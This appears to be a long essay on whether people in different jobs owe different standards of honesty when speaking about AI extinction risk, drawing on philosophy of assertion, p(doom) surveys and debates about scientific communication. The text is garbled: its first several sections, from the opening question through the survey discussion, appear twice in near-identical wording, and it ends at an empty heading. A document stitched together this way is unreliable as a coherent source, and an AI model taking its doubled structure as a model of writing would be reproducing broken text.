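# Do scientists, campaigners, teachers and therapists owe different standards of candor about AI risk?

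## What is at issue when the same belief is voiced in different jobs?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being or permanently take control of the future from humanity. Scientists testify about this danger to legislatures, campaigners speak about it at rallies, teachers answer pupils' questions about it, and therapists meet clients who cannot sleep for worry about it. Each job has its own customs, and often its own written rules, about honest speech. It is an open question whether the standard of honesty itself differs between jobs, or only the circumstances in which people have to meet it.

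A hypothetical researcher thinks there is a 15% probability that AI will cause human extinction this century. That number is her credence in the claim. On Monday she tells a legislative committee that the chance is roughly one in seven. On Wednesday she tells a rally that AI could kill everyone they love. On Thursday she tells a class of sixteen-year-olds that some scientists are very worried and others think the worry is overblown. On Saturday she volunteers as a therapist, and when a frightened man asks whether he will see his daughter grow up, she says he very probably will.

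All four statements fit a credence of 15%, but someone who heard only one would get a different impression of her view depending on which one it was. The committee would guess about right. The crowd might guess 50% or more, the pupils would have no way to guess, and the client would probably guess a figure near zero. The question is what she owes each of them.

### What an assertion requires

To assert something is to say that it is so, in a way that invites others to take it as true. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of rule for when an assertion is proper.

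The most demanding family of rules ties assertion to the facts. Timothy Williamson's rule, the starting point of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, is that one must assert something only if one knows it. He draws his evidence from ordinary talk, where "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply to a flat statement, even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge, and a speaker who falls back on "well, I think so" has weakened the claim. In the best-known example, many people find it wrong to tell someone flatly, before a large lottery is drawn, that her ticket will lose, although it almost certainly will. Williamson's explanation is that nobody knows it yet. Matthew Weiner defends a weaker rule, that an assertion need only be true, and uses predictions to support it. Someone who looks at the sky and says that it will rain before dark seems to do nothing wrong,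 though she can hardly know it. Nearly everything people say about AI catastrophe is prediction, so Weiner's cases matter more here than in most conversations.

Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey hold more forgiving views, on which a speaker needs only good grounds for what she asserts. A passenger reads the timetable and tells a stranger that the train leaves at ten past nine, not knowing that the railway cancelled it an hour ago. What she said is false, but she had good reason to believe it, so on these views she asserted it properly. Williamson would answer that she broke the rule but has an excellent excuse.

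The remaining family demands sincerity, meaning that speakers should assert only what they believe. G. E. Moore illustrated this demand with the sentence "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do", which might well be true but which nobody can sensibly say. Paul Grice's version is a little weaker. It forbids saying what you believe to be false, so someone with no opinion either way would not violate it.

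People usually believe what they have good grounds to believe, but Lackey describes cases in which they don't. In what she calls a selfless assertion, a speaker asserts a conclusion she doesn't believe. She has excellent evidence for it and sees how strong that evidence is, but something unrelated to the evidence keeps her from believing it. Suppose a careful review persuades the researcher that the evidence supports a chance of about 5%, but after a year among frightened colleagues she cannot stop believing it is 15%. Lackey's rule would let her tell the committee that the chance is 5%, but a rule of sincerity would not. Under the sincerity rule, she could still say that the evidence points to 5% and that she herself is more worried than that.

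Saturday's client wants to hear "AI will not wipe us out", which the researcher thinks is 85% likely to be true. A lottery ticket is far more certain to lose than that, yet people still balk at the flat statement that it will lose. Anyone who accepts the knowledge rule must therefore forbid her to give him that reassurance. Those who require only good grounds might allow it, depending on how good the grounds have to be, but they already have to explain why the lottery statement sounds wrong. She plainly disbelieves the opposite sentence, "AI will wipe us out", so she has good reason to talk in probabilities instead of making either flat statement.

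### What a stated probability asserts

Her number is informally called p(doom). When she says "15%", a listener may take her to be reporting her own confidence, or to be claiming that a reasonable person who weighed the evidence would arrive at about 15%.

The difference becomes clear when someone asks how she knows. If she was reporting her own confidence, the question has little point, because she knows her own mind better than the questioner does, and no discovery about AI could show that she misreported it. Her report easily meets even Williamson's strict rule. If she was speaking about the evidence, she has to produce it, and she can be sincere but wrong.

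Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to present-day AI, has put the probability at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN, in a remark quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and passing on a "gut feeling". Taken at his word, Hinton is only describing his own gut feeling when he gives the number.

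That disclaimer leaves a puzzle, because a legislature invites a scientist on the assumption that her confidence reflects more than a gut feeling, and she knows this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who runs a long series of surveys of AI researchers, gives two reasons why guesses are useful. They refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and policy is a bet on guesses whether or not anyone writes them down. Neither reason requires the numbers to be accurate, and Grace says that they should count as rough estimates. An expert's p(doom) is probably most naturally read as a report of her own confidence, with an implied promise that she reached it by thinking about the evidence. If that promise is false, or much weaker than the audience supposes, she needs to say so, as Hinton did.

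A listener who hears only a percentage must also guess which event and time span the speaker means. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The invented researcher's figure covers the rest of the century, but Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, replying to a colleague's resignation in September 2026, spoke of the next decade.

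### How far informed opinion spreads

Individual estimates of AI risk range from very low to almost 100%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, considers any figure a wild guess and the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people have access to much the same public evidence. Their wide disagreement is a reason to doubt that the evidence determines a precise number, and so a reason for the researcher to say "my estimate is 15%" rather than "the chance is 15%".

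Surveys narrow the range of estimates less than one might hope, because the results depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, ahead of a summit for their field, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that such a group leans towards people who have already decided the risk is worth devoting their careers to, and including only those who consented to publication made the sample more selective still. The question also combined two outcomes that respondents distinguished. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment,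 which that person thought need not make the future bad.

The newest published survey of AI researchers at large that gives a figure for extinction dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and put different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen subgroups. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used those answers as the human benchmark in November 2026, and reports that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. Grace's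 team repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she said the results were coming soon.

The gap between that median and that mean matters for anyone who quotes the survey. Most researchers gave low figures, and a minority gave very high ones, which pulled the average up. The invented researcher, at 15%, could truthfully be described as either slightly less worried than the average AI researcher or three times as worried as the typical one. Among the summit's attendees, she would be near the bottom of the middle half. She would count as an optimist in the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, where people answered a slightly altered version of the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5% before the event and attributes it partly to the self-selected sample.

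## What is at issue when the same belief is voiced in different jobs?

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Scientists discuss this danger when they testify to legislatures, campaigners when they speak at rallies, teachers when they answer pupils' questions, and therapists when they meet clients who cannot sleep for worry about it. Each job has its own customs, and often written rules, about honest speech. It is an open question whether a speaker's job changes what honesty requires of her, or only the circumstances in which she must meet the same standard as everyone else.

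Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. That probability is her credence in the claim. On Monday she tells a legislative committee that the chance is roughly one in seven. On Wednesday she tells a rally that AI could kill everyone they love. On Thursday she tells a class of sixteen-year-olds that some scientists are very worried and others think the worry is overblown. On Saturday she volunteers as a therapist at a clinic, where a frightened man asks whether he will see his daughter grow up, and she tells him that he very probably will.

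All four statements are consistent with a credence of 15%, but each audience, hearing only one of them, would get a different impression of what she thinks. The committee would guess about right. The crowd might guess 50% or more, the pupils would have no way to guess, and the client would probably guess a figure near zero. What does she owe each of them?

### What an assertion requires

To assert something is to say it in a way that invites others to take it as true. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of rule for when an assertion is proper.

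The most demanding family of rules ties assertion to the facts. Timothy Williamson's rule, the starting point of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, is that one must assert something only if one knows it. He points out that in ordinary talk "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair reply to a flat statement, even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge, and that a speaker who answers "well, I think so" has weakened the claim. Many people also find it wrong to tell a lottery ticket holder flatly, before the draw, that her ticket will lose, although in a large lottery this is overwhelmingly probable. Williamson explains this by saying that nobody knows it yet. Matthew Weiner defends a weaker rule, on which an assertion need only be true, and supports it with predictions. Someone who looks at the sky and says that it will rain before dark seems to do nothing wrong,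 though she can hardly know it. Since nearly everything people say about AI catastrophe is prediction, Weiner's cases matter more here than in most conversations.

Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey are among those who defend a more forgiving standard, which requires only that speakers have good grounds for what they assert. Suppose a passenger reads the timetable and tells a stranger that the train leaves at ten past nine, not knowing that the railway cancelled it an hour ago. Her statement is false, but she had every reason to believe it, so on this view she asserted it properly. Williamson would answer that she broke the rule but has an excellent excuse.

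The remaining family of standards requires sincerity, meaning that speakers assert only what they believe. G. E. Moore illustrated its pull with the sentence "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do", which might well be true but which nobody can sensibly say. Paul Grice's version is a little weaker. He tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false, so someone with no opinion either way would meet his standard.

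People usually believe what they have good grounds to believe, but Lackey discusses cases in which they don't. In a selfless assertion, as she describes it, a speaker has excellent evidence for a conclusion and recognizes its strength, but fails to believe the conclusion for reasons unrelated to evidence, and asserts it anyway. Suppose a careful review persuades the researcher that the evidence supports a figure of about 5%, but after a year among frightened colleagues she cannot shake off her 15%. She may tell the committee that the chance is 5% under Lackey's rule but not under a rule of sincerity, which would still let her say that the evidence points to 5% and that she herself is more worried.

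Saturday's client wants to hear that "AI will not wipe us out", which the researcher thinks is 85% likely to be true. A lottery ticket is far more likely than that to lose, yet people still balk at the flat statement that it will. Anyone who accepts the knowledge rule must therefore say that she can't offer the reassurance. Those who require only good grounds might allow it, depending on how good the grounds have to be, but they still have to explain why the lottery statement sounds wrong. Since it is doubtful that she may offer the reassurance, and she disbelieves the opposite, "AI will wipe us out", she has good reason to talk in probabilities.

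### What a stated probability asserts

People informally call her number p(doom). When she says "15%", a listener may take her to be reporting how confident she is, or to be claiming that a reasonable person who weighed the evidence would arrive at about 15%.

A speaker may be reporting her own confidence or making a claim about the evidence, and the difference matters when somebody asks how she knows. If she was reporting her confidence, the question has little point, because she knows her own mind better than the questioner does, and no discovery about AI could show that she misreported it. Her report easily meets even Williamson's strict rule that people should assert only what they know. If she was making a claim about the evidence, she has to produce that evidence, and she can be sincere and still be wrong.

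Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to present-day AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and passing on a "gut feeling". Taken at his word, Hinton is only describing his own gut feeling when he gives the number.

That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the reason legislators invite a scientist to speak. They suppose that her confidence reflects more than a gut feeling, and she knows they do. Katja Grace, who leads a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, defends the usefulness of guesses on narrower grounds in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that guesses are enough to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that policy depends on guesses whether or not anyone writes them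 down. Neither point requires the numbers to be accurate, and Grace herself treats them as rough estimates. An expert's p(doom) is probably most naturally read as a report of her own confidence, with an implied promise that she reached it by thinking about the evidence. If that promise is much weaker than her audience supposes, she needs to say so, as Hinton did.

Speakers also differ in the event and the time span they have in mind. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The invented researcher's figure covers the rest of the century, whereas Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, replying to a colleague's resignation in September 2026, spoke of the next decade, as Common Dreams reported. A listener who hears only a percentage has to guess which event and time span the speaker means.

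### How far informed opinion spreads

The individual estimates that Axios collected cover almost the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, considers any figure a wild guess and the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These people have access to much the same public evidence, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports any precise number. That gives the researcher a reason to say "my estimate is 15%" rather than "the chance is 15%".

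Surveys only partly narrow the range of estimates, because the results depend heavily on who responds. In February 2026, ahead of a summit for people in AI safety and existential risk, leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that such a group leans towards people who have already concluded that the risk deserves their attention, and including only those who consented narrowed the sample further. The question also combined two outcomes that some respondents considered separately. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought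 need not make the future bad.

The newest published survey of AI researchers at large that gives a figure for extinction is much older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Random subgroups got different versions of the extinction question. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used those answers as the human benchmark, and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, and in October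 2025 she described the results as coming soon.

The survey's mean is well above its median because most respondents gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. The invented researcher's 15% is slightly below the mean and three times the median, so someone quoting the survey could truthfully present her as either less or more worried than other AI researchers. Among the summit's attendees, she would be near the bottom of the middle half. At a Harvard event on the subject, she would have counted as an optimist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the question was 50.5% before the event began, probably in large part because of who chose to attend.

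Some researchers reject the exercise. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions from Grace's team and declined to answer. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports his complaint that many of them started from a doomer's perspective. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking for probabilities masks the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. In mid-2024 they instead asked AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This is consistent with the 5% median, since someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about something nearer and more likely.

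Grace defends the survey by noting that her team's invitation never mentioned risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%. That is good evidence that worried people did not skew the sample. But it also makes the 5% harder to present as a considered judgment, because people who had barely considered the matter gave the same median.

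*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a view about policy, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could hold it as firmly as someone who puts it at 50%.

Chatbots now give estimates too. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He cautions that model outputs are not beliefs and may suggest a consensus that humans do not share. A pupil who checks Thursday's lesson against a chatbot may well get a figure near 10% that does not express anyone's belief.

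### Lying, misleading, withholding and candor

A speaker lies when she asserts something she believes is false, usually to make someone else believe it. If the researcher told her client that she thought the risk was almost zero, she would be lying to him.

Misleading is broader, because it means leading a listener to a false belief, whether or not any sentence is false. Suppose that at Wednesday's rally, after ten minutes on human extinction, she adds that experts see a better than 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030. Her source is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to bring catastrophic outcomes within five years if business went on as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic in that paper if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100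 billion. The crowd, still thinking about extinction, would go home believing that the experts had put the chance of extinction above 10%, which they never said. The crowd's belief would be just as false whether she misled them on purpose or through carelessness.

Withholding means not saying something one could have said, and it need not mislead anyone. If a client asks his therapist for her estimate of AI risk and she says she would rather not give one, he learns that she has an estimate and is keeping it to herself, though he may suspect that it is high.

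A candid speaker not only avoids lying but also volunteers what listeners need to avoid being misled about the subject or about her own view of it. She can be candid about one and not the other. On Thursday she could describe every survey fairly but conceal her own estimate of 15%, and on Monday she could state that estimate frankly but never mention that the median AI researcher said 5%. The rules of assertion are little help with either omission, because they govern what a speaker may assert and don't require her to follow one true statement with another. None of her four talks contains a lie, so if she wronged anyone that week, she did it through what she chose to say and what she left out.

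### What a role might change

A role is a job or position with a recognised purpose and duties, which listeners may or may not know the speaker holds. It might change five things for the researcher:

1. How much evidence she needs before she asserts something. A remark that is fine among colleagues at lunch may have too little behind it for a committee that is about to write a law.
2. Whether she must believe the claim. A teacher may set out a position she rejects, and a campaigner may read aloud a statement that her organisation wrote.
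3. What she must volunteer. The committee perhaps has a right to hear about the 5% median without asking. It is less clear that the client needs a tour of the surveys on Saturday.
4. Which purposes may guide her selection among true things. She would pick different facts to inform a vote, to win one, or to help a man sleep.
5. What her listeners take for granted, which together with what she takes for granted makes up their common ground. People at a rally expect one side of the case, while pupils may suppose that their teacher is giving them all of it.

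On one of two rival accounts, a single standard of honesty applies to everybody, and roles change only the setting in which a speaker has to meet it. Whether an omission deceives then depends mostly on what listeners take for granted. A crowd that knows it is hearing a campaigner already allows for the missing half of the argument, so she can leave it out without deceiving anyone, but the same omission in a classroom would deceive. Sanford Goldberg's theory of assertion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is an account of this kind. He proposes one rule, that a speaker must have the relevant authority for what she asserts. How much authority she needs depends on what everyone present could reasonably take to be mutually believed about their interests, their need for information and the prospects of getting good information on the subject. Philosophers in a seminar may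 therefore assert things that nobody knows, since all of them understand that knowledge is scarce there. A workshop of AI safety researchers resembles the seminar, but a class of sixteen-year-olds doesn't, because the pupils may have no idea how little anyone knows.

On the other account, each role has its own standards, which come from its purpose, whatever the audience expects. A campaigner's job is to make the best case for one side in a debate where opponents will make theirs, and a therapist's first concern is the client's recovery. A therapist could therefore be right to keep her 15% to herself even if her client had assumed she would tell him. It could also be wrong for a scientist to give a one-sided account, even to people who expected one.

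In most real cases the two accounts give the same verdict, since listeners usually know whom they are listening to. They give different verdicts when listeners don't know. Suppose a campaign hires the researcher to address one audience and a school hires her to teach another. Neither audience knows who is paying her, and both take her for an impartial expert. She tells both that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, but leaves out that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. If the omission is acceptable when she is campaigning but wrong when she is teaching, her role makes the difference. If it is wrong in both cases, the only excuse for campaigners who leave out such facts elsewhere is that their listeners know they are campaigners.

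## Must scientists believe what they assert, and may they shade it for the public?

Scientists are a useful test of whether a job brings its own standard of honesty, because philosophers have argued both that it does in their case and that it doesn't. Some hold that a scientist writing for colleagues may put forward conclusions she doesn't believe. Some also hold that a scientist speaking to the public may hide her doubts, or give a more precise figure than she has, when this helps listeners reach the truth. The arguments for these two permissions are separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Both matter to the researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 15%, since she writes speculative papers for other specialists and also testifies about the same subject to a committee.

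### Conclusions written for colleagues

In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) discuss the results that scientists announce to one another in journal papers, preprints, posters and conference talks. They imagine a scientist called Zahra, who spends months testing a new hypothesis by the best methods of her field. She knows that the existing research as a whole doesn't support the hypothesis, and she doesn't fully believe it herself. She argues for it anyway in her abstract, her conclusion and her talks. The reviewers are sceptical too, but they think the work is careful and valuable, and the journal publishes it. Later research shows that the hypothesis was false.

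Dang and Bright think Zahra behaved as a scientist should, even though she broke all three kinds of rule that philosophers have proposed for assertion: her conclusion was untrue, the total evidence didn't support it, and she didn't quite believe it.

Their historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. Between 1907 and 1912 he argued in a series of papers that X-rays and gamma rays were streams of particles, each a neutral pair of one positive and one negative charge. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Bragg knew that Charles Barkla's scattering experiments supported the pulse theory. In 1908 he nevertheless wrote to Nature that the experimental proof for gamma rays carried with it, "almost surely", a proof for X-rays. Two years later he told a German colleague, Arnold Sommerfeld, that the neutral pair was only the best model anyone had yet and that he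 had "no right to claim more". In 1912 physicists diffracted X-rays through crystals, which ruled out his theory. Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for crystal research that grew out of this work, and Barkla won one in 1917.

Dang and Bright use the episode to show why science needs people to publish claims that turn out false. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays, which behaved more like particles when they hit matter, while Barkla's had lower energy and behaved more like waves. Their conclusions contradicted each other, and both turned out to be false. But because both published, physicists could compare their results and discover that how X-rays are produced changes their energy. A rule that scientists may publish only true conclusions would have blocked the papers that led to this discovery.

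Dang and Bright argue that a rule requiring good evidence does little better if a scientist has to count all her evidence, including the record of research like her own. In fields with sparse data and weak signals, most published findings may be false, and a scientist who knows this may have to admit that her latest result is probably false too, however careful she was. If she reasons that way, she won't believe the result, so she couldn't publish it under a sincerity rule either. Dang and Bright find this perverse, because only scientists who had never looked at their field's record, or who thought themselves an exception to it, would be free to publish. They suggest instead that a conclusion is fit to publish if it would be justified for someone whose only evidence was the new study, properly done, and the earlier work the field expects an author to consult.

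The argument about Zahra is stronger than the evidence about Bragg. Bragg hedged a good deal in print, and his letter to Sommerfeld describes a provisional attachment to the theory rather than disbelief. His most embarrassing phrase, "almost surely", came two years before that letter, and he may have grown less confident in between. Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, even takes the words "no right to claim more" as a sign that Bragg accepted a duty to believe what he published and was trying to respect it.

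Buckwalter defends that duty. He says authors needn't believe every sentence they print, but they should believe their central claims and their account of the evidence. Zahra could still publish almost everything. She believes that her experiment supports the hypothesis, so she could write that, but she couldn't write that the hypothesis is true. Buckwalter expects this habit to make authors match the strength of their claims to the strength of their evidence, and to let readers trust the parts of the research they can't check. Dang and Bright concede that scientists could reword their papers in this way, but say they care less about wording than about which ideas colleagues decide to test. The disagreement is therefore about how Zahra should phrase one sentence in her abstract, which matters mainly if some readers will take that sentence at face value.

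Buckwalter is tempted to suppose that several fields accept a rule that scientists must believe their published conclusions, but he notes that nobody had investigated this systematically. His own case consists of arguments about what would happen without the rule. He gets some support from a "loss of confidence" project in psychology, in which researchers announce that they no longer believe one of their earlier findings. Readers would learn very little from these announcements if they had never assumed that the researchers believed the findings in the first place. Buckwalter also allows that some rule-breaking may do good. He cites computer simulations of simple question-and-answer exchanges, in which the community did best when nearly everyone kept to the truth and a small minority did not. If publishing works similarly, an occasional researcher like Zahra could be useful even though her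 conduct would make a bad general rule.

### What colleagues take for granted

In *Science, assertion, and the common ground*, Dethier (2022) holds that Zahra may publish but denies that scientists have a standard of their own. He starts from an everyday conversation in which two friends wonder whether P is true and agree to assume Q for the sake of argument. One works out that Q implies P and announces, "Therefore, P!" She doesn't know that P is true, but her friend doesn't object because Q is, for now, part of their common ground. Someone who walked in just before the announcement might reasonably ask why she was so sure.

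Dethier thinks scientific papers work much the same way, except that nobody announces the assumptions. Specialists already know the older results and often disagree about what they show. An author therefore sets aside, or "brackets", the disputed results and reports what the new evidence suggests by itself. Two habits of scientists support this description. Bayesian statistics requires a starting probability for the hypothesis, and scientists who use it often choose a neutral one or try several instead of consistently using their own. Specialists also write long review articles for each other, which they would hardly need if every ordinary paper weighed the whole literature.

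Bracketing can greatly change what readers conclude. Suppose an experiment on AI models produces a result that is four times as likely if some alarming hypothesis is true as if it is false. A reader who starts from even odds should now put the hypothesis at 80%. A specialist who had put it at 5%, based on earlier work, should move to about 17%. An author who calls the hypothesis "probable" is reporting the result from even odds. Colleagues can adjust for the earlier work themselves, but readers who have never heard of it will come away believing the probability is something like 80%.

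Dethier's own example of this going wrong is an imaginary climate scientist called Edward, whose new way of estimating how much humans have contributed to global warming gives a lower figure than earlier estimates. Because thirty years of research points the other way, Edward realises that the most likely explanation is a fault in his method, but he can't find one. He is certain that news outlets that deny climate change will seize on his paper. He writes that the new evidence "strongly indicates" a smaller human contribution. His colleagues understand that someone should examine the method, while the outlets tell their audiences there is no need to act.

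Dethier says Edward did wrong because he wrote for specialists when he knew that others would be reading. The same sentence would have been acceptable at a closed conference, or in a world where nobody outside the field cared about the climate. The science and Edward's job are the same in all these cases, and only the audience differs. This is good evidence that one standard applies to everyone and that its demands vary with what listeners take for granted.

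Dang and Bright would not defend every public use of Zahra's freedom. They exclude statements to policymakers from their argument, and give the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example of testimony that must meet a different standard. They warn that a layperson who read only specialist journals might decide that scientists constantly report falsehoods. So even on the most permissive view here, the researcher can't justify telling Monday's committee something she disbelieves by pointing out that scientists do this in journals. The exclusion doesn't settle Edward's case, because he wrote a journal paper and didn't address policymakers.

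One could say instead that Edward did well as a colleague and badly as an expert. Dethier finds a view of this kind in Will Fleisher's work. On this view, scientists sometimes offer a claim as evidence and sometimes advocate it as an idea worth pursuing, and different standards apply in each case. Dethier replies that scientists nearly always have several roles at once and must fulfil the duties of all of them together. An actor who shouts "Fire!" to people who don't realise she is acting isn't excused by having acted well. He is less sure of his starting point, and admits that scientists may have no good reason to assert things they don't know and that the practice may be merely widespread carelessness.

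### AI risk papers with outside readers

AI safety researchers discuss much of their work with each other in public. They post preprints before journals review them and argue on open forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a reporter can read a half-formed idea within minutes of it being posted.

Suppose the researcher posts an essay on the forum concluding that "catastrophe is the likely outcome". For the sake of the essay, she assumes that AI systems have become far more capable than people, that companies still train them by today's methods, and that no government has stepped in. On those assumptions, she puts the chance of extinction at 70%. But she thinks there is only a 20% chance that all three assumptions hold, so this scenario adds 14 percentage points to her overall estimate, and a few less likely scenarios bring it to 15%. Regular readers of the forum know that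 the conclusions of such essays are conditional, but a journalist who quotes hers will attribute to her a view more than four times as pessimistic as her own.

By Dethier's standard, her sentence was fine for the regulars, but it remains open whether she should have expected the journalist. He grants that most cases are less clear than Edward's, because authors can seldom predict who will read their work. A doctoral student who posts a technical note about one training method can probably assume that only specialists will read it, but a researcher who testifies to legislatures and then writes about human extinction under her own name can't.

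She can fix this easily. Many writers on these forums open with a line labelled "epistemic status", where they say how confident they are in what follows. A journalist may leave that line out, so it is safer to put the condition in the sentence people are likely to quote: "If these three things hold, catastrophe is the likely outcome, but I doubt that all three will." This also helps her colleagues, because a critic can see at once which assumption to attack.

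Sceptics about AI risk face the same problem. A scientist might argue in a paper that present models can't carry out long plans, and set aside several studies that suggest they can. If she knows that lobbyists will present the paper to legislators as proof that there is nothing to regulate, she is in almost exactly Edward's position.

Bold claims do draw attention to neglected ideas, and qualifications make papers slower to read. Bragg's theory provoked useful experiments partly because he pressed it so hard. Dethier still suspects that scientists in general should hedge more, because many people believe that a single study settles a question, and each unqualified conclusion encourages that belief. His advice seems right for AI risk, where outsiders are already listening for predictions of doom.

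### The case for shading the truth

Hedges that help a colleague can lose a general audience. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this difficulty to Discover magazine in 1989. He said scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts and exceptions, but as human beings they also want to make the world better. That requires public support and news coverage, which he said come more readily to people who offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." Critics often quoted the passage without that last sentence, as if he had recommended exaggeration, and Schneider complained about it for years.

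With its ending restored, the statement expresses a hope that scientists won't have to choose. It gives no guidance to a scientist who does have to. The philosopher Stephen John has since offered some in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, where he denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023) sets out his reasoning in detail in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* before she attacks it.

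John begins with how non-experts learn from science. They can't check the evidence, so they rely on two judgments, usually without noticing. The first is that scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists assert a claim, the best explanation is that it has met scientific standards. The second is that a claim that meets those standards deserves their acceptance. Someone who distrusts climate science typically rejects the first judgment and thinks politics or money explains what the scientists say. Someone who ignores astrologers may grant that they follow astrology's standards faithfully, but sees no reason to accept them.

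A panel's spokesperson may privately disagree with its conclusion and still be right to announce it. A scientist shouldn't assert something based on evidence that nobody has reviewed, even if she firmly believes it. Neither judgment depends on what the speaker believes, and John concludes from this that sincerity is irrelevant.

John's argument against openness and transparency starts from the mistaken picture many people have of how science works. They may think, for instance, that good scientists are never stubborn, although a new theory often needs stubborn defenders until the evidence comes in. If they see real research up close, they may decide that scientific institutions have failed when they haven't. John's example is "Climategate". In 2009, shortly before an international climate summit, someone published a large number of emails between climate scientists, one of whom wrote of using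 a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". Many outsiders mistook this for fraud. John says better education might eventually cure such misunderstandings, but in the meantime openness can destroy trust that people were right to have.

John treats honesty about uncertainty similarly. He concedes that it should be the default, but policymakers want clarity and may take an admission of doubt as a sign of incompetence or a reason to delay. He imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf near the sheep and knows that the townspeople will come only if he shouts that there is a pack. The shout is false, but it gets them to believe something true and important, that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent opposite of misleading, and thinks a climate scientist might do the same by giving a figure more precise than the evidence allows.

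John does say that scientists must not engage in "wishful speaking", by which he means passing on poorly established claims to serve some goal other than true belief. *Scientific deceit* (John 2018) builds this limit into a general account of how scientists deceive, with pharmaceutical research as the main example.

His point about sincerity seems largely correct, provided the spokesperson makes it clear that she is speaking for the panel. Nobody who hears "the panel concluded that" will be misled about her private opinion. The arguments against openness and honesty go much further, because following them requires the scientist to leave false beliefs in place or create new ones.

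Even if John is right about the climate, his argument justifies very little shading by AI researchers. Climate scientists, like the shepherd who has seen a wolf, have a well-established conclusion towards which they could "well-lead" the public. No conclusion about human extinction by AI is as well established. Surveys of different groups of specialists have produced medians of 5% and 25%, and some researchers reject the question. If the researcher told the committee "one in three" so that its members would feel the urgency, she would be giving them a figure that is higher than her own estimate and that nobody has established. John's own rule against wishful speaking seems to forbid that.

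### What John's critics say

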